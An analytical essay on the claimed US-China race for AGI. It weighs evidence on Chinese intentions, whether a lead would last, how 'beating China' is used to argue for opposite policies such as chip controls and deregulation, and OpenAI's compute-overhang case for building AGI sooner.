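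*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress. DeepSeek's R1 model set off talk of a "Sputnik moment" and a plunge in American technology shares, although later analysis suggested that anyone extending existing trends could have predicted a model about that good.

### Whether the Chinese government wants AGI

China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), according to Transformer. The initiative is meant to bring AI applications into every industry, much as the earlier Internet+ programme did with the internet. Its most urgent aims are to promote economic growth and address the country's demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology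 at Brookings, describes the attitude as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

The AI+ Initiative, a public plan, does not mention AGI. This must count as some evidence against a race, because American officials would reasonably have treated a stated goal of AGI as powerful evidence for one. The omission is weaker evidence than a mention would have been, since a government with a secret AGI project would hardly describe it in instructions to its ministries.

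In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious phrasing to mean that the government has not committed itself to any specific approach. That seems right, but the government may still want to build AGI even if it hasn't decided how. The Chinese term is also vaguer than the English one. Transformer gives "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a more direct translation, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that equals a human mind. The most natural reading is that the Chinese government is interested in AGI but gives it much lower priority than putting AI into factories and hospitals.

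Chinese companies are less reticent. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", as some evidence that it is. An executive who says the company wants to build AGI may be describing a research programme or trying to attract investors, and the same doubt applies to Altman's statements. A company's ambition becomes the state's only if the state funds it or takes it over. Chan thinks that AGI is not the overriding goal even for most of the founders who mention it.

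Some of China's leading scientists also disagree with American laboratories about how to build AGI. The American laboratories have mostly bet on scaling, or training language models with ever more compute. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this will work. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, believe that true AGI must have a body and deal with the physical world. Their view makes the evidence about China's aims harder to interpret than either side usually acknowledges. Americans looking for signs of an AGI effort look for gigantic data centres. If Zhu and Yao persuaded the government, the effort would involve building robots, and it would look just like the industrial policy that sceptics of the race cite as proof that China wants something else.

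### Looking for a crash programme

In a crash programme, the Chinese state would pool money, chips and people to reach AGI quickly. The best evidence against one is that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as Transformer reports. Chips are scarce in China and spread across companies, so a government that expected scaling to produce AGI soon would have a strong reason to pool them.

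Money is a weaker indicator. Transformer notes that Zhipu raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Zhipu is a middling Chinese company and OpenAI is the best-known American one, but the national figures are similarly lopsided. Chan cites estimates that American companies will together spend at least a trillion dollars on data centres and computing infrastructure in 2027. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that China's government has announced it will invest 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics.

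Lower spending by Chinese laboratories shows less ambition only if they could have spent more, and American export controls have limited what they can buy since October 2022. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, who was defending those controls, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." The problem was access to chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to stake everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. We would therefore expect them to spend modestly whether or not they wanted to race, and their spending might not stay modest if chips became plentiful.

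Some evidence does point to something more intense than ordinary competition. Chinese authorities have reportedly warned leading figures in AI not to travel to the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives two reported motives: the travellers might be pressured to reveal confidential information, or the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. A government worried about the first must think its experts know something worth stealing. But secrecy in the nuclear arms race went much further, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It would be odd for a state to guard its AI researchers like nuclear weapons designers while letting them give away the models they build.

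Chinese companies have also been accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges and some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's accusation serves its interests, because it competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports to China, but its figures are specific and distillation is common in the industry. If the accusation is accurate, Chinese companies are working hard to keep up with American ones and are willing to use deception to do it. But this is poor evidence of a state programme to reach AGI *first*, because distillation teaches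 a follower what the leader's model can already do, and commercial rivals would want that whatever their government thought about AGI.

China clearly competes in AI, and its government has some interest in AGI, but there is no good evidence that it had begun a crash programme by late 2026. A hidden programme is possible, but the government would have to leave the companies' chips where they are or conceal moving them.

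Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the race claim, in a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argues that the story of the two countries racing for supremacy began as a fiction and largely remains one. He points out that a race requires both sides to be trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West, where people use them to justify policies that favour AI companies. His argument is more careful than the chapter's title, because it allows for ordinary competition and leaves open that the fiction could come true.

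The part of his thesis about who promotes the story is separate from the part about what China is doing. American companies profit from the claim they spread, which is a reason to check it, but concluding from this alone that it is false would be the genetic fallacy. The evidence on compute and planning has to show that it is false, and it largely does. Still, the idea of a race is not wholly foreign to China. Edelman agrees that "race" is too simple a word, but thinks that Americans use it largely to rationalise policies after the fact, while in China a political and economic imperative to race is more "baked into the dynamic".

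Denying the race can also be convenient for anyone who wants AI companies regulated or hopes for a treaty with Beijing. The people who deny it in print are a fairly small circle. The writer of Transformer's article is a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though Chan and Edelman reached much the same view of Chinese policy from a different professional background.

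### Whether being first would matter

Even if China did start racing for AGI, how much the United States should worry would depend on the last part of the race claim, that the first to arrive gains lasting dominance. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no end point. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but AI capabilities keep accumulating, and a country that leads one year can be behind the next. They argue that new weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, so the only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to conquer the rival or destroy its ability to do research. Arbel and Tokson think that anyone who means this by "winning" should say so. Altman has come close, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which reports that he told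 employees about proposals for developing AI safely, including a scenario in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

Their other main argument is that knowledge about AI leaks, so a company that makes advances also helps its competitors advance. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 secret, but releasing the model showed rivals that the approach worked, so they could redirect their efforts toward it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technical leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and researchers who change jobs.

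This described 2024 better than it describes 2026. Anthropic kept a model of the Mythos class from the public for four months, and when a company withholds its strongest models, rivals can't distil them and can infer less about them. Rivals can still learn from spies and departing employees, and Arbel and Tokson expect a real race to involve plenty of espionage. But theft is a slower and less certain way to get that information than a product launch.

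The most serious reply to them is that AI might improve itself. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its systems start speeding up its research tenfold. By the time the other country reaches the same point, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Whether it then keeps its lead depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the level of a country's AI, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A* to the power *p*, and the rival follows the same curve six months behind. If *p* is less than 1, the rival's level gets ever closer to the leader's in percentage terms. If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential and the rival stays at a constant fraction of the leader's level. If *p* is more than 1, the leader's percentage lead grows faster and faster.

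Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound in this way. They say that returns to research usually diminish, and that making a model ten times larger has tended to improve it by a fixed amount rather than a multiple. They expect progress to run into shortages of hardware and electricity, and electricity is China's strength: in 2024 it added about a third as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has. (Arbel and Tokson mistakenly write that it added more than the whole grid.) Once Chinese systems also began to improve themselves, the gap would close.

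The evidence from 2026 fits their argument less well than the evidence they had when they wrote in May. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, without help, about 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In November it found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with its early 2025 estimate of about seven months.

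A shortening doubling time could mean that *p* is above 1, or just that companies are spending more. The share of research that AI does is also different from how much it speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because this calculation leaves out the help AI gives with the remaining 74% and the experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run, but 1.35 is still far from tenfold. As of late 2026, AI is plainly contributing to AI research, but nobody has shown that the contribution compounds fast enough to make a lead permanent.

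A weakness in Arbel and Tokson's answer is that it assumes a follower would catch up as soon as it reached the same stage. Automated AI researchers run on chips, so if the United States has several times as much compute as China, it can run several times as many of them. China's cheap electricity would not make up for the chips it lacks. Even so, a large lead might not bring dominance, because China has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent. Policymakers still can't dismiss the possibility of lasting dominance. This year's evidence has strengthened that part of the race claim the most, but it has no bearing on whether China is racing.

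### How belief in a race can start one

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which two states arm to protect themselves, each sees the other's precautions as a threat, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants supremacy, and it might happen with AI.

American officials come to believe China is racing for AGI. They restrict its supply of chips, cut back safety rules at home and say they seek "global dominance". Officials in Beijing, who can't be sure of American intentions, see a rival trying to cripple their industry while hurrying toward a technology its own leaders call decisive. Even those who thought AGI was hype now have to ask what happens if the Americans are right. They put more money into domestic chips, tell their experts not to go abroad, and perhaps begin an AGI project as insurance. American analysts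 then report that China is restricting its scientists and building up its own chip supply, as a country in a race would. This strengthens the original belief, and the next round of American measures is harsher.

Parts of this have happened. Chan says the chip controls have slowed Chinese laboratories in the short run but given Beijing more reason to build a self-reliant semiconductor industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and Chinese retaliation as a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places like the Taiwan Strait. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens with the race for global dominance. One Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing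 for safety guardrails.

Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the two sides may not agree about what is at stake. Nuclear deterrence worked, to the extent that it did, because both governments knew what a bomb would do. If some officials believe that AGI means control of the world and others think of it as a useful new industry, each side will misjudge how far the other is prepared to go. People have also wrongly believed they were in a close race before. Scientists on the original Manhattan Project feared that Germany was close to a bomb, but the German programme never came near one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a government which wrongly thought it was in a close race for AGI could take risks that make catastrophe more likely.

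Advocates of racing reply that China would race anyway, so American restraint would forfeit a lead and prevent nothing. The 2017 plan gives them some support, because it came five years before the main chip controls and shows that Beijing's wish to lead in AI is not just a reaction to Washington. But it doesn't show that Beijing would race to AGI, which is the point in dispute. The record since then fits neither side's view well. American politicians and executives have talked loudly about a race for years, and China still has no visible crash programme. If China was always going to race, or if American talk was going to provoke it, it should have started by now. A shortage of chips could explain why it hasn't, as could disbelief in Beijing that AGI is near.

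The security dilemma also weakens later evidence about China's intentions. The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has wanted to race for AGI all along, and then learns that China has centralised its compute. Suppose also that, in a calm world, the chance of centralisation was 60% if Beijing had always wanted to race and 10% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the analyst's estimate should rise from 20% to 60%. But if the United States has spent years declaring a race, even a government with no such ambition might centralise its compute out of fear. If that raises the 10% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the analyst's estimate should rise only to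 about 27%.

An analyst who ignores this will think that events have proved the hawks right. The hawks would be right that China was by then racing, and the United States would have to deal with that whatever had caused it. But the fact that China was racing would not show that the race had been unavoidable.

Some evidence would still be informative about Beijing's aims. Chinese decisions made before an American provocation are better evidence than those made after one, and so are internal documents that explain the reasons for a decision. Another test is to offer limits that bind both sides. A government that races out of fear has much more to gain from such an offer than one that wants supremacy, although either might refuse if it thought the other side would cheat. In the spring of 2026 the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, according to Transformer. That September, nine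 years after his briefings about a Chinese Manhattan Project, Altman said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI (Fortune, 2026).

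## How "beating China" came to support opposite policies

Politicians in both American parties say that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. This premise is weaker than the race claim, because a person can accept it without believing that China is trying to build AGI. But these politicians disagree about policy. Mollenkamp reports in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* that early in 2026, members of Congress cited competition with China as a reason to waive environmental rules for mineral refineries, to burn more coal and to stop selling chips to China. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained that talk of winning the race had become commonplace: "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

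### Withholding chips and selling them

The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, and the best chips for it are American designs, so officials saw restricting chips as the way to slow China down. Their concern grew after ChatGPT came out the following month. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying that senior Biden officials told them privately that everything they did on AI was meant to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch".

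Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a similar case from outside government. He warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of allied countries build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance.

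The case for selling chips starts from the same premise. David Sacks has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if Chinese companies have a reason to develop their own. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, R Street extends the argument to other countries, which it says are pushing out American suppliers because Washington explained its export controls so badly.

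Donald Trump's administration has acted on both arguments. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with Biden's rules, then allowed them after Huang lobbied the president in person. Huang argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American designs, according to Phenomenal World (2025). In January 2026 the administration eased licensing for the more powerful H200 and collected a 25% tariff on the sales. In November it tightened controls with rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). A day later Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Huang's interim successor, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

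Everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Meta and Amazon, whose trade association opposed tighter controls. Anthropic makes models, not chips, and the controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with it on price. Biden's officials had nothing to sell, but some came from organisations that had recommended tighter controls, so their reputations depend partly on whether the controls work.

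Part of the disagreement is about what winning means. Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first. For Sacks, winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling chips to China could easily help his goal and hurt theirs.

The rest of the disagreement is about how far the controls set Chinese laboratories back and how much they speed up Chinese chipmaking. Suppose the controls delay Chinese laboratories by 12 months over the next few years, but also give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, and better domestic chips later make up eight of those months. The United States then gains four months overall. If the better chips instead speed up the laboratories by 18 months, the United States loses six. The setback comes first, so anyone who expects AGI soon will care about it more than about Chinese chips ten years from now.

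The evidence is better for the setback than for the later catching up. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and that Chinese companies adapted with permitted hardware, models that need less compute, and better software. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about the chip bans. Four years after the controls began, Chinese customers were still buying billions of dollars' worth of American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were as good. Nvidia could reply that it wanted to preserve this dependence, but dependent customers still get the compute and can use it to train models that compete with American ones.

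### How safety advocates used the argument

People worried about catastrophic risks from AI helped bring about the export controls. In 2021 a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, a few officials did the key work on the 2022 rules. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission, and others who came through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded that think tank and another influential one, RAND. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It had given OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

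The premise suited these advocates because a country with a comfortable lead has time to test its models carefully. Containing China was also probably an easier case to make in Washington than the danger of AI escaping human control. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

None of this shows that safety advocates used China as a pretext. Foundations tend to fund people who already share their outlook, so a think tank that supports export controls may have supported them before it received a grant. But the funding does show that safety advocates, like AI companies, had money behind their version of the argument. Transformer is a fairly credible source on this point because its own main funder, as the article discloses, is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

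In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner instead called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He profits if governments and companies take his advice, but someone who sincerely believed his argument would have made the same investments.

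### China as a reason not to regulate

In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, and said that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to try to charm the Chinese government. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but each attitude to China suited Facebook at the time. In 2019 the AI Now Institute observed that talk of an "AI arms race" was becoming more common, and found that its loudest proponents came mainly from the technology industry and the defence establishment.

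California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the warning was right only if safety tests would seriously burden companies that could spend that much. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them, not that it would help China.

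OpenAI used the premise more broadly. According to Transformer, its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. On copyright, OpenAI argued that Chinese developers will train on whatever they like, so American companies that cannot will fall behind. But many copyright holders want to be paid rather than to ban training on their work. If the government compensated them from public funds, American companies could train on everything. Competition with China supports that arrangement just as well as one in which nobody pays copyright holders, which would be worse for them and cheaper for the taxpayer.

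Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, has argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Complying with 50 sets of rules could well cost more than complying with one, but that is a reason for a single federal law, strict or lenient, which the moratorium did not include. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

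### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have asked companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to Fortune (2026). "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

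Other accounts give different reasons. According to newspaper reports that The Decoder summarises, Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, warned Trump between Wednesday evening and Thursday morning that the reviews could slow AI development. Semafor adds that the campaign worked because Musk and others found allies among White House economic officials and the vice president's staff. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Scheduling may also have been a factor, since Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several chief executives could not attend the signing.

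If Trump simply hates regulation, he would have disliked the order regardless of what China was doing. The anonymous source disliked it too, and may have attributed their own reasons to him. Twelve days later, though, Trump signed a similar order, which was also voluntary but asked for no more than 30 days of review, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

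The review was shortened from 90 days to 30 over twelve days in which the American lead over China can hardly have changed. Someone who believed the lowest published estimate of that lead, about three months, could reasonably object to a 90-day review and accept a 30-day one. But a president who wanted to placate some powerful callers and then announce a compromise would have done the same, so his remark about China does little to explain his decision.

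That September the heads of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Altman, backed a coordinated slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump rejected it because he saw AI as a contest with China. Trump also suggested that winning would help address AI's risks, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). But a slowdown that included China would leave the American lead roughly unchanged, so wanting to beat China is a reason to refuse one only if China would not agree to it or would cheat.

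### Studies of the argument and its audience

*When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and the writer of Transformer's article on the subject, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China since 2017. The article, which draws heavily on the paper, follows the argument through congressional testimony, advertisements, essays and submissions to government, and sets out the contracts, donations and investments of the people making it. Both find that the industry has used the argument to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. For example, the chief executive of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

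This historical method is good at showing who said what and what they stood to gain, but it can't show how often the argument changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers would also need to look at cases where advocates invoked China and lost, like the moratorium, and at similar bills that passed or failed without anyone mentioning China.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' AI advances American values. She calls the last "AI nationalism". William Dally of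 Nvidia, for instance, urged senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area".

Another witness, Rijul Gupta, who ran the technology company DeepMedia, cautioned senators against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation. He treated heavy regulation as a Chinese practice to avoid, whereas Zuckerberg feared that Chinese companies would get ahead because American rules were too restrictive. Both could be partly right, since a government can be strict about political speech and relaxed about facial recognition. Still, a senator who listened to both would conclude that China was a reason not to regulate, whether or not China regulated its own companies.

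Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but only eight of the 21 witnesses she lists were there purely as representatives of technology companies. The others included professors, media executives, a state official and former employees of AI companies. She also illustrates her themes with examples but does not count how often they came up. Her study therefore shows that the argument was in circulation and that some senators repeated it, but not how common it was.

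The public seems less excited by the race than Congress is. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 37% of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical", according to Mollenkamp, but someone can want their country to lead and also want strict rules. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80% of respondents were concerned about AI. The pollster Dan Cassino thinks the race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republican voters. He doubts that it will make people accept higher energy bills, because voters have mostly rejected a similar trade-off over the war in Iran.

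### Telling an idle premise from a disputed step

People can draw opposite conclusions from one premise in good faith. Two doctors may agree that a patient has an infection but disagree about whether to operate. Advocates of selling chips to China and advocates of withholding them would both say that America must beat China, so hearing it gives a legislator almost no evidence about which policy is better. The legislator has to ask what else must be true for each policy to follow from that premise.

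Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does this for deregulation. He identifies three assumptions and rejects them all: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that the extra speed helps security more than the loss of oversight harms it. As evidence that a lead won't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His opponents could use this evidence too, because a country with a very small lead could lose it through a short delay. But they would then have to explain why such an easily lost lead is worth giving up safety rules for.

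Other policies need different assumptions, and for each there is a finding that should trouble its supporters.

| Policy | What must be true besides "we must beat China" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | The controls slow Chinese laboratories by more than they speed up Chinese chipmaking | Chinese chips improve much faster than they did before the controls |
| Sell chips | Keeping China dependent is worth more than the compute it gains | Chinese customers buy American chips and develop their own just as quickly |
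| Suspend state AI laws | Differing state laws delay companies by enough to matter | Companies keep up their pace after a strict state law takes effect |
| Loosen copyright | Paying for training data would put American models behind | Companies that license their data keep up with those that don't |
| Refuse a slowdown | China would reject limits or cheat | Beijing accepts limits that outsiders can verify |

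Advocates who disagree only about these steps should be able to say which findings would change their minds, and should do so when they see those findings. If the premise matters little to them, they will keep the same conclusion even when the facts about China change.

David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, so the model's success can't have been the reason. The revocation may still have been good policy, but Sacks had reached his conclusion before he had this evidence. Companies also oppose regulation in places where China is less of a concern. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looked at 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international summits, and found 249 instances that fitted patterns of industry influence over regulation. Complaints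 that "regulation stifles innovation" and about "red tape" dominated the most common type, and neither complaint depends on competition with China.

It also helps to look for cases in which beating China would conflict with the speaker's interests. Hess (2026) reports in *US still pinning down AI approach* that in August 2026 the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, over the objections of Nvidia and other technology companies. Nvidia can oppose the ban and still consistently argue for beating China, since Chinese models can run on American chips. But its view of how to beat China has always suited its sales, so we can't tell from its record whether it cares about anything else. Anthropic's support for export controls is just as convenient. Its support for pre-release testing is a little more informative, because testing could delay its own models, which suggests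 that Anthropic does not put speed against China above everything else.

By these tests, the dispute over chips looks mostly real. The two sides have different goals and expect different, measurable effects. The need to beat China seems to matter much less to companies arguing against regulation. They have cited China in opposing rules on facial recognition, safety testing and copyright, and their conclusion stayed the same as Chinese AI went from a distant threat to a close competitor. The argument may still sway some listeners, though less reliably than its reputation in Washington suggests, given that 99 senators voted to drop the moratorium on state AI laws.

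Nvidia's halt in shipments could help settle the argument about chips. If Huang and Sacks were right, Chinese chipmakers should now win customers and improve faster than they did while the H200 was on sale. If Biden's officials were right, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind because they lack compute. If both happen, the sizes of the two effects will matter. The rules on overseas data centres changed in the same week, so nobody will be able to fully isolate the effect of the halt, but both sides could commit to their predictions now.

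## The claim that building AGI sooner is safer

OpenAI says it will operate as if the risks of AGI are existential, yet it is trying to build AGI quickly. In its February 2023 strategy post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that the two could be compatible because if AGI comes sooner, the step from AGI to far more powerful systems will probably be more gradual, and a gradual step is easier to make safe.

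This argument is very convenient for an AI company because it makes building quickly seem cautious and pausing seem reckless. Within a year, though, Altman was reportedly pursuing a plan that went against his own reasoning.

### The compute overhang argument

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A compute overhang is available compute that AI developers are not yet using, and that could make progress sudden once they do. Altman expected shorter timelines to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", in a passage that the journalist Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, quoted a year later. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

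1. While AGI development waits, spare compute accumulates, because factories keep making chips and the chips keep getting cheaper.
2. The more spare compute there is when somebody works out how to build AGI, the faster the takeoff, because developers can immediately train larger models and run many more copies.
3. A slower takeoff is safer, because researchers have more time to find problems by experiment and society has more time to adapt.
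4. So it is safer to develop AGI earlier.

In 2023 AI developers still had room to grow, although it was reasonable to think that few AI chips were unused. Lovely recalls Elon Musk's remark that May that GPUs were "considerably harder to get than drugs". In *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, Scott Alexander (2024) estimated very roughly that OpenAI had used one two-thousandth of the world's computing capacity for six months to train GPT-4, its best model at the time. Much of the world's capacity was in phones and laptops, which are useless for training a frontier model, so developers had less room to grow than this estimate suggests.

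The jump in available compute after a pause in AI development depends on how fast the chip supply grows during the pause. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI developers are using every suitable chip in the world and then stop work for four years. If the supply grows by 50% a year, they return to 1.5⁴, or about five, times as much compute and can use all of it at once. Without the pause, the same growth would have been spread over four years, and they could have studied their models at every stage. But if AI developers are the chipmakers' main customers, the supply might grow by only 5% a year without them. They would then return to only 1.05⁴, or about 1.2, times as much compute after the same four-year pause.

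Compute can also jump without any delay. If investors built enough factories to grow the chip supply fivefold in one year, developers who had never paused would get as much new compute that year as developers who paused got after waiting four years.

Alexander estimates that algorithms improve roughly tenfold every five years. If researchers kept improving them during a pause, developers could make a sudden gain even with the same chips. That would strengthen Altman's case, although it is hard to find better algorithms without training large models to test them.

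Even if building AGI sooner slows the takeoff, it leaves less time to prepare beforehand. Hadshar and Lintz acknowledge this drawback in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a fuller defence of the argument, but they argue that the trade is worthwhile because time during takeoff is more useful than time before it. Researchers can probably learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous system than from a month of thinking about one in advance. But nobody knows how much more, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on that.

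Hadshar and Lintz also list possible causes of a sudden increase in available compute. One is a moratorium on large training runs, so opponents of a pause can use the overhang argument against it. Another is a sudden increase in the money available for chips.

### Up to $7 trillion for chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion for a project to make AI chips, and was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. According to Fortune (2024), $7 trillion was 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023. Daily Sabah reported that the project was meant to ease the shortage of chips for models like ChatGPT.

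Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything like $7 trillion, but pointed out that 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. He argued that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he was worried about. He wrote that cheaper compute speeds up AI "without any necessary increase in understanding".

Alexander made the same objection. As he reads the original argument, a company that pushes current chips to their limit makes later progress safer, because AI can then improve only about as fast as the chip supply grows, which is normally slow. A sudden, very large increase in the chip supply lets AI improve quickly again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a reader in the discussion under Lovely's article, was harsher: "The entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move."

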